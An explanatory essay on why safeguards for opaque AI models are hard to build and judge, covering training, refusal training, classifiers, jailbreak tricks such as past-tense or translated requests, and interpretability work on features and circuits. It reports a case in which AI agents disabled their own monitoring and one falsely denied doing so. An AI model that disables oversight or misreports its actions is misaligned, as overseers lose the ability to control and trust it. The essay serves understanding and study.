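# Why safeguards for poorly understood AI systems are hard to develop, and who should judge them

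## How AI models are made and what counts as a safeguard

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from data to do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, summarising documents and writing software. The best-known kind is the large language model, which works mainly on text and underlies products such as ChatGPT. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Engineers produce them by training, a largely automatic process, and cannot fully explain how the finished model turns a given input into an output. This opacity is often called the black box problem.

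Opacity matters because frontier models can do serious harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a note published shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Developers and governments rely on safeguards, meaning any measures intended to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Developers may build these into the model, place them around it or adopt them because the law requires it. How far anyone can trust safeguards on a system that nobody fully understands is partly an engineering question, and who should judge whether they are good enough is partly a political one.

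### Training, release and the contrast with ordinary software

A language model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. These set the strength of the connections in a neural network, which is made up of simple calculating units arranged in layers. The network receives text as numbers, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

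A model's parameters start out random, so its output is gibberish. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next word. Suppose a passage reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. An algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error, then adjusts them all slightly in the directions that reduce it. Next time the probability might be 0.21 and the error 1.56. The update is written w ← w − η∇L, where w stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest and η for the small size of the step. After an immense number of these steps, the network contains patterns that capture grammar, facts and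 some ability to reason, though nobody chose those patterns one by one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, says pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

After this stage, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers shape its behavior through post-training. They adjust the parameters so that the model imitates examples of good answers, then let it produce its own answers, score them, and adjust the parameters again to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters supply some of the scores, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an account of the model's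 training and safety tests, OpenAI also uses such scoring to train models to produce a chain of thought (written working) before they answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training intended to align the models with the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

The scores used in training measure only part of what developers want. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model can predict the next word well without giving accurate or useful information. Training on human approval can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

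Before release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, to make an AI system. An agent is an AI system that can also act. Its software gives the model tools, such as a browser, a memory and control of a computer, and the agent works through a task in many steps with little human supervision. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

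Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for tipping. If the tip goes astray, another programmer can look for the faulty code and correct it. AI systems, he says, borrowing a colleague's phrase, are "grown more than they are built". An engineer who inspects one finds billions of numbers and no line that amounts to "refuse dangerous requests". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, where they say that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

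This contrast can be exaggerated. Large conventional programs also surprise their authors, and AI developers choose a great deal, including the design of the network, the data and the scoring method. Amodei compares developers to a gardener who can use a trellis to control roughly where a plant grows, but not its exact shape. However, developers have no dependable way to trace a particular behaviour to a cause that a person can understand.

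### One safeguard in its possible forms

Suppose a developer wants to prevent an AI system from helping people with biological weapons. The developer can begin before training by removing certain virology papers from the training text. Bengio and colleagues find that such filtering works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Filtering is also expensive at the scale of training data and prone to error, since the same paper may help both a vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon.

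Developers can next train the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI trained Astra on real and artificial conversations about dangerous biology and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks on the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2%, against 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers had built the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the score. Refusal is still a learned tendency rather than a written rule, and researchers have obtained forbidden answers from various models by putting the request in the past tense, translating it into Swahili or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Newer models resist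 most of the known tricks, but attackers keep finding others.

Filters around the model can catch some of what refusal training misses. At OpenAI, a fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scans conversations for biological or cybersecurity content. Whatever it flags goes to a slower model, which assigns the draft answer to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is too high. In higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it works, and can pause an answer partway through while a separate check examines it. These filters are also trained models, so they are opaque too.

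A user can spread a harmful project over several sessions or accounts so that no single exchange looks harmful, so OpenAI also monitors patterns of use. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get closer automated review and sometimes human review, and the company can restrict, suspend or ban them.

Developers can also restrict who may make certain requests. Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those filters for people and organisations that the company has vetted. OpenAI has similar programmes. Under the standard safeguards, its model Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a security flaw is real, compared with 92% under the access meant for approved defenders.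 Developers can also hold a model back, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections.

Most of these measures depend on the developer controlling the weights. Once anyone can download them, nobody can recall the copies, and a user can run the model without the filters or account checks and retrain it until the refusals disappear.

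Lawmakers also impose duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, require developers of advanced models to disclose how they manage certain risks. Other safeguards don't change the AI system at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety research into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience, and lists the screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA under resilience. Such screening can help because a would-be attacker who has got an answer from a chatbot still needs materials.

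These safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic accepts that its filters will block some harmless requests, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer networks. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The 82.9% is well below the 98.2% in OpenAI's own jailbreak test. The two tests used different questions and scoring methods, so the gap does not mean that either result is wrong, but it shows how much a safety figure depends on who sets the test.

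Because each measure sometimes fails, developers combine several, a practice known as defence in depth. If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same disguise fools every layer, one in ten still gets through. OpenAI trains its models' refusals of dangerous biological requests separately from its classifiers to reduce overlap between their misses. The remaining overlap is hard to estimate without knowing why each layer fails.

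### Who counts as an expert

Specialist knowledge of these systems is spread across several groups that have access to different information. Developers know what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model performed on internal tests. They also work with models more capable than any they have released. Outside researchers can examine open-weight models closely, but few could afford to build a frontier model to check a developer's account of one.

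Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and what they learn depends on the access they get. OpenAI gave four private firms an interface that showed the stage at which its safeguards had stopped an attack. None found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. Testers without such an arrangement may see much less. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic's misuse filters refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model, and some testers withheld confidential prompts because of the company's data retention policy. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, with contributions from external evaluators.

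Regulators have legal powers that the other groups lack, but they depend heavily on what developers disclose, and some public bodies struggle to build up technical staff. Developers largely decide whether to release their models. For Astra, OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from an internal advisory group, which had a fuller report than the public. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

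A non-expert here is anyone without specialist knowledge of how to build or test AI models. This includes most legislators and judges, and most of the people a failure would hurt.

### An argument from opacity to public authority

Opacity bears on authority as well as on engineering. An argument that connects the two has six steps:

1. Nobody fully understands current frontier models.
2. Without understanding, nobody can predict their behaviour well enough.
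3. Safeguards need such prediction.
4. So nobody can give assurance that the safeguards will work.
5. If experts lack the knowledge, their claim to decide alone weakens.
6. So the public should have a larger say.

Assurance here means justified confidence, which others can check, that a system will stay within stated limits. People who know the technology well support the engineering half of the argument. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that computer scientists cannot yet offer the robust, quantified guarantees expected in mature safety-critical industries. Amodei argues that because developers do not understand the mechanisms inside their models, they cannot meaningfully predict certain harmful behaviours and so struggle to rule them out. He was arguing for more research of a kind that Anthropic invests in, though admitting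 ignorance about one's own product is not an obvious way to promote it.

Each step of this argument can be challenged. Full understanding may not be necessary, since governments manage economies with some success although nobody fully understands them. Prediction may be possible without understanding, if enough testing reveals stable patterns. Barez and colleagues treat it as an open question whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Safeguards also differ in how much they depend on prediction. Refusal training has to work on requests that nobody has thought of, whereas a laboratory supplier can check a DNA order without knowing anything about the chatbot that suggested it. Finally, a level of assurance too low for a power station might be enough for a homework assistant.

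The argument's political conclusion can be wrong even if its engineering claim is right. Experts who only partly understand AI systems may still know far more than anyone else, and weakening their claim to judge safeguards does not by itself strengthen the public's. It could equally favour independent inspectors or a slower pace of release. The public's claim might also have a different basis, since people who bear a risk may be entitled to a say in it however well experts understand the systems.

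## What it means to understand an AI model

The argument from opacity starts from the premise that nobody fully understands current frontier models. Whether that is true depends on what understanding a model involves. Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot says yes. This is wrong, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. Someone who wants to understand the mistake might want to know any of five things:

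1. how the developer made the model
2. how often the model gets questions of this kind wrong
3. whether it will get a particular question wrong
4. what inside the model caused the wrong answer
5. how to correct the behaviour without causing new problems

A person can know one of these without knowing the others.

### One wrong answer, five kinds of knowledge

Developers know almost everything about how they made a model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers can record every parameter and calculation. Developers could search the training text for passages that recommend ibuprofen to people on warfarin. If they found one, they still wouldn't know whether it caused the mistake, because the same text probably contains many correct warnings.

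People outside the company know much less about how it made the model, but for a different reason. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, separates transparency from interpretability. A company that keeps its training data and system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question) secret could choose to publish them, but it could not publish an explanation of the network's inner workings, because it doesn't have one.

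Developers can also predict some averages well. As they train larger networks on more data with more computing power, the average error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. In its simplest form the law is L = aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Developers use the law even though, according to Simon and colleagues, nobody knows why the error follows such a law and no theory can reliably derive b from the data and the design of a realistic network.

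Finding out how often a model gets drug questions wrong requires testing it on such questions, because its average error in predicting words does not measure this. If a model answers 20 of 1,000 representative questions wrongly, its error rate on similar questions is probably between about 1% and 3%. Anyone with access to the model can run such a test, so this kind of knowledge is not limited to developers.

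A model's particular abilities are harder to predict than its average performance. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* describes how Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI tried to teach models to add. The models memorised the sums they saw and failed on new ones. Then the researchers accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and found that a model could now add numbers it had not seen together before. This surprised them even though they knew exactly how they had trained it.

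Predicting a single answer without running the model is harder still. With the randomness in word choice turned off, a developer can usually repeat the warfarin question and get the same wrong answer, but this only shows how the model responds to questions someone has thought to ask. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball suggests why there may be no quicker way, using the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out the whole computation. Neither Ball nor Wolfram proves that this holds for language models, though the record so far is consistent with it. OpenAI has more access to its models than anyone else, yet *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that the company had observed in them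 over the previous six months.

A causal explanation of the warfarin answer would identify what went wrong inside the model. Perhaps the model confused ibuprofen with paracetamol, which doctors more often recommend to people on warfarin. Or perhaps it detected the danger but gave a soothing answer because human raters had rewarded such answers in training. These causes call for different repairs. To decide between them, researchers would have to find the suspected step in the network, alter it and see whether the answer changed. They can sometimes do this for simple behaviour, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the available explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities. Asking the chatbot why it said yes is a poor substitute, because its reply is another output of the same network and may have little to do with what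 caused the first.

Developers have a good deal of coarse control over their models. They can train the model on corrected answers about warfarin or add a warning to the system prompt. Salvaggio notes that a single line of hidden text gave Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, its distinctive style. Developers have much less fine control because they cannot simply edit the faulty connection. After the repair, they would have to check whether the model also warns about naproxen, a similar painkiller, and recognises ibuprofen by its brand names, and whether it has started to warn people off harmless combinations. These checks would cover only the cases the developers tried.

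The developer knows how it made the model, can measure how often it fails and can usually push its behaviour in a chosen direction, but has little ability to foresee a particular failure or explain one afterwards. Although Simon and colleagues are confident that a theory of deep learning will come, they expect it mainly to describe averages over many parameters and examples. It would favour accurate predictions of the typical case over strict limits on the worst case. Such a theory would be more useful to engineers designing better models than to someone who needs to know whether a safeguard will ever fail badly.

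### Opacity, and the trouble with the word "interpretability"

Philosophers of science wrote about opacity before large language models existed, because computer simulations raise a similar problem. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the most widely cited definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to knowledge of its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. Opacity, on this account, depends on who is trying to know the process and when. A calculation that is opaque to a patient can be clear to an engineer, and one that is opaque now can become clear later.

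The warfarin answer poses a problem for this definition. The developer's engineers can print out every multiplication that led to it. If those are the elements that matter, the engineers have them all on record and still do not know why the model was wrong. Humphreys quotes a similar point from the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could find turbulence or temperature. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. This definition suits AI models better because it counts the engineers' difficulty as opacity even though they have the full record, and it allows opacity to shrink gradually as research advances.

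"Interpretability" is a less settled term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) complains that researchers often call their models interpretable without saying what they mean, and finds that they use the word for several different ideas. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians can prove how the training process will behave. Others want only an explanation after the fact, such as a sentence of justification or a similar past case, which may leave the mechanism as obscure as before.

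Frontier models fall far short of the standard that a person can work through the calculation. A network that uses a trillion parameters for each word needs about two trillion multiplications and additions per word, which would take a person more than 60,000 years at one per second. Lipton observes that very long lists of rules also fail this standard, so even a simple type of model is not always comprehensible. Human beings fail all the tests of transparency. Doctors can give reasons for a recommendation, but the process that produces those reasons may be separate from the one that produced the recommendation.

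Lipton also describes a model that researchers trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients who also had asthma as being at lower risk, probably because doctors had treated them more aggressively and fewer of them died. The model described the records correctly, but if a hospital had used it to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. A good average score on old records would not have exposed this problem. Even a complete account of the model's arithmetic would not have been enough, because the cause was how the hospitals treated patients. Understanding a model well enough to use it safely can require knowledge of the place where people use it.

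### Does nobody understand AI?

In January 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". The claim has since become common in journalism. The Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called it indisputable that AI companies don't know exactly why or how their models work. In a later instalment, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote more carefully that the people building AI "don't fully understand it".

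In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, a post on the magazine's blog, Robin Hill disputes Welsh's statement. Hill maintains that computer scientists know exactly how deep learning works, and calls a neural network a "white box" that crunches numbers in plain view. Hill and Welsh are largely talking about different things. Computer scientists do know how a network is made and what arithmetic it performs, as Hill says, but Welsh is right if the question is why the arithmetic yields one answer and not another.

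Hill also argues that a machine has no reason to divide the world as people do. People expect a network that recognises dogs to contain some unit that stands for a wet nose, and they call the network mysterious when they can't find one. If Hill is right, the cause of the warfarin mistake may have no name in ordinary language. That would make explanation harder, but not impossible. Hill's example of an arbitrary scheme is the old Western theory that traced personality to blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm. Scientists replaced those concepts with others that explained more, and they could also develop better concepts for neural networks. The mismatch is also only partial, because researchers have found patterns inside networks that match human concepts.

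Salvaggio argues that talk of black boxes benefits AI companies, because it makes a product they cannot fully control seem awe-inspiring and draws attention away from decisions about data and design that they could disclose. Salvaggio writes that "we know how LLMs work", in that they associate words in a vast mathematical space, but concedes that how the network draws particular correlations from its training data remains opaque. Word association would account equally well for a correct answer about warfarin, so it cannot explain the wrong one.

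In 2025 Amodei made the stronger historical claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is hard to defend if taken literally. Bayer was selling aspirin by 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it reduces inflammation until 1971. Smiths were hardening steel by plunging it hot into water many centuries before anyone could describe the change in its crystals. Simon and colleagues add that engineers built steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat engines, and that early aeroplanes likewise helped prompt the theory of flight. A footnote in Amodei's essay lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain, though few of these are technologies.

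A narrower version of the claim is still true. Smiths could not see the crystals in their steel, whereas AI developers can inspect every number in their product and still cannot say what most of them do. Long experience also made up for missing theory more easily in the older cases than it can with AI. The aspirin tablets that doctors prescribed in 1960 contained the same molecule as those of 1900. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and people use a single model for medical questions, legal letters and computer code. What users learn about a model in one job may therefore not apply to its successor or to another job.

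### The airliner comparison

Perhaps the opacity of AI models is nothing special, since millions of people reasonably fly in aircraft that no one fully understands. The Seattle Times' *The quest for simplicity* (1983) said that no single person knew how to design or build the Boeing 757, and that even a modest group could not understand all its complexities. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein, in a post that Tanglao (2026) quotes, makes the same point about the telephone network and concludes that people's knowledge of complex technology is always partial. Hochstein thinks AI will make this worse, but regards the situation as an old one.

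The comparison treats knowledge divided among many people as if it were knowledge that nobody has. Boeing's 747 had about 4.5 million parts and some 75,000 engineering drawings. For each important part, someone could say what it was for, how much strain it would bear and what would happen if it broke. Boeing also had ways to combine this knowledge. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Boeing's engineers used a new method, fault tree analysis, to see how the failure of one part or system would affect others. In such an analysis, engineers start with an event they want to prevent, such as the loss of all braking, and work backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. A brake specialist and a hydraulics specialist can each check their own branch of the tree without understanding the other's.

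The people who built the chatbot's model can describe the data they collected and the training they ran, but there may be no specialist who can explain why it approved ibuprofen, because nobody designed the part that failed. Humphreys draws a similar distinction. When scientists divide up a large project, no one person understands all of it, whereas computational processes are opaque because their calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

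The contrast is not absolute. Hochstein points out that many programmers fundamentally misunderstand processors and operating systems, and specialists in separate parts can still miss a danger in how those parts interact. Even so, the comparison shows that safety does not require one person to understand the whole system. An airliner meets a more modest standard, under which someone can answer each important question and others can check the answer. AI developers often cannot meet this standard for questions about why a model behaved as it did.

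### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that AI models will remain partly opaque even as research matures. Cheng starts by assuming that a large language model can be fully explained, meaning that some set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on every possible input. Such a set of rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as "if this, then that" instructions. But forty years of experience have shown that expert systems are weaker than language models. So no set of rules can cover everything a language model does, and the assumption must be false. Cheng concludes that whatever makes these models more useful than expert systems is exactly what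 nobody can fully explain.

Cheng illustrates the point with Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the previous stroke. These quantities all depend on one another and vary continuously. In Cheng's view, no list of separate rules, however long, can capture such a skill, and a language model's abilities are of the same kind.

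The argument's weak step is its definition of "fully explained". A neural network is itself a set of written instructions, made up of its parameters and the operations that combine them. Those instructions reproduce everything the model does, so if they count as readable rules, some set of rules is exactly as capable as the model. If they don't count because they are too long for a person to take in, the argument shows a limit on what people can read rather than on what rules can do. Either way, the failure of the expert systems people wrote in the 1980s cannot show that every possible set of rules would be weaker than a neural network.

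Explanations in other fields are rarely complete lists of rules. A doctor can explain a patient's fever by an infection without being able to predict every patient's temperature in every circumstance. Similarly, researchers might establish that the chatbot approves ibuprofen because it confuses two drugs, and confirm this by showing that the answer changes when they remove the confusion. They would then have explained the mistake without understanding most of the model. The paper's conclusion is less dramatic than its title, because Cheng accepts that such local causal understanding is possible and worth pursuing.

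A system can also be valuable when people can explain how it works. Pharmacies use software that checks prescriptions against a list of known drug interactions. Its rules are readable, and for the warfarin question it would be more useful than a chatbot that gets the answer wrong.

Some of the argument holds despite these objections. Cheng cites a mathematical result that any explanation much simpler than the model it describes must be wrong for some inputs. A short, complete and exact account of a frontier model is therefore unlikely. Ball draws a similar conclusion from Wolfram's work, but expects engineers to make models fairly predictable even if nobody can fully explain them. If Ball is right, safeguards could improve a great deal without a full explanation.

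### When the developer has no explanation

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One later falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI suggested this might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

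OpenAI had made the models that powered these agents, and it could reconstruct what they did and some of the reasoning that led up to it, but it could not explain why they had read ordinary instructions in that way. "Over-persistence" names the pattern without identifying what in the training or the network produced it. The cases show that a leading developer with complete access to its own models can fail to explain conduct that bears directly on safety. They do not support Cheng's claim that full explanation is impossible, because the company is still investigating and may find the cause.

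Cheng recommends that developers rely less on training models to behave well and more on limiting what they can do, because a limit such as a permission control works whatever is happening inside the model. The OpenAI cases only partly support this advice. The monitoring was an external safeguard, and it failed because the agents could change it. OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable, which it can do without knowing why these two agents acted as they did. But until it knows why, it has little basis for predicting which other instructions an agent might take as permission, or which other safeguards an agent might weaken.

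## What researchers can see inside a model

OpenAI could say what its two agents did to their monitoring, but not why. The network's activations while the agents worked might hold an answer. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from internal evidence like this. Barez and colleagues call the work mechanistic interpretability when researchers also change something inside the network to see whether the behaviour changes.

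### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest approach is to study one neuron at a time. A neuron is one of the network's calculating units, and its activation is a single number that depends on the text. Researchers could label a neuron "ibuprofen" if it were active whenever the text mentioned ibuprofen and inactive otherwise, and if altering it changed what the model wrote about ibuprofen. Some neurons behave like this, but in language models a single neuron often responds to several concepts with nothing obvious in common, a property called polysemanticity.

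The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. A layer with only two neurons, for example, could represent three drugs by giving each its own pair of activations: (1, 0) for warfarin, (−0.5, 0.87) for ibuprofen and (−0.5, −0.87) for paracetamol. Plotted on a graph, these would be three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Someone watching only the first neuron could not tell ibuprofen from paracetamol, because both give −0.5, but someone watching both neurons could. The scheme works only when the text mentions one drug at a time. If it mentions ibuprofen and paracetamol together, their activations add up to (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of warfarin.

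Packing concepts together in this way is called superposition. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1%. A large layer can therefore hold many more concepts than it has neurons, with little confusion, as long as only a few are active at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

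### Splitting activity into features

If concepts are directions across many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on the activations from one place in the model. It turns each set of activations, h, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds h as Dz, where D is a dictionary of directions and z gives the amount of each direction to use. Training minimizes ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, the second adds up the amounts in z, and λ sets the second term's weight.

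In the two-neuron example, a dictionary with only the neurons' axes needs amounts of 0.5 and 0.87 to rebuild ibuprofen, a total of 1.37. A dictionary with a direction for ibuprofen needs a single amount of 1. Training therefore favours a dictionary with one direction per drug. Researchers call such a direction a feature if it corresponds to a concept and affects what the model does. They have used sparse autoencoders to find millions of candidate features in large models.

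Researchers, or another language model, label each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages in which it is most active, but the label can mislead. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that were both active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to passages about green and favoured green-related words in the output. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes programmers use for green, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about those codes.

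Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of lookalike features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect a particular answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, Claude scored 0.446 with the standard descriptions. It scored 0.355 when it was also told which later features each one connects to. Ten groups is a small sample, but 0.446 is close enough to guessing to suggest that the standard descriptions are a poor guide to what a feature does.

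The dictionaries are also unstable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Features can also miss cases they seem to cover. A feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. A dictionary is one workable description of the activations, and others may reconstruct them equally well.

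### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features does not show how they lead to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) linked features into a chain using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a step in the calculation by predicting the output of part of a layer from its input, again using a small number of active features. Anthropic's researchers trained one with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. On average, about 235 features were active for each word or word fragment. Substituting the features for the model's neurons gives a replacement model with parts that people can label.

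The replacement is inexact, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that make its activations match the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what information passes from earlier words to later ones. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to a later feature by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and connects to a "Texas" feature with a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1. The map of all these contributions is called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program discards the least influential ones, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

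*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, the Texas features and the features for naming a capital activated features that push the model towards "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

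Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. After fixing the features' labels and groups, the researchers tested it by altering the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital changed little, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which would be unexpected if it had merely memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

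*ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling that Anthropic's researchers did by hand, reports that earlier work by other researchers found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses ordinary neurons to trace the process in that model on 50 questions about state capitals. Individual neurons may therefore be more useful than the superposition hypothesis suggests, although Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on all their measures.

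Later papers give less support to a more famous finding from the same study. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". They concluded that Haiku plans its rhymes, although they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. *What's the plan?* (2026) objects that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds a readable rhyming circuit in larger open models, but these models do little planning before they begin the second line, and the relevant features become active only partway through it.

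*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a stricter test on open models, with criteria registered in advance. The researchers pushed a model towards a rhyme word at the line break and let it write the whole next line. One scoring method overstated how often the models planned, because it counted lines that began with the injected word and then ended with it or a rhyme. Once the researchers allowed for this, the pushes produced no genuine changes of rhyme. Haiku may still plan where these models do not, but a convincing intervention on a few examples from one model is weak evidence for a general claim about how language models write.

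### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. In Haiku, its average error in rebuilding activations was 21.7%, after adjusting for their size. In a separate test on a much smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement without the correction terms, and its most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts where the original was very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

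Some failures follow from the method's design. It copies the attention patterns without explaining them, and sometimes they contain the part that matters. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model had determined this. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may invent an answer because a feature for "can't answer" failed to become active. When Haiku refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, the graph contained almost nothing but error nodes for the scrambled words and could not show what had led to the refusal.

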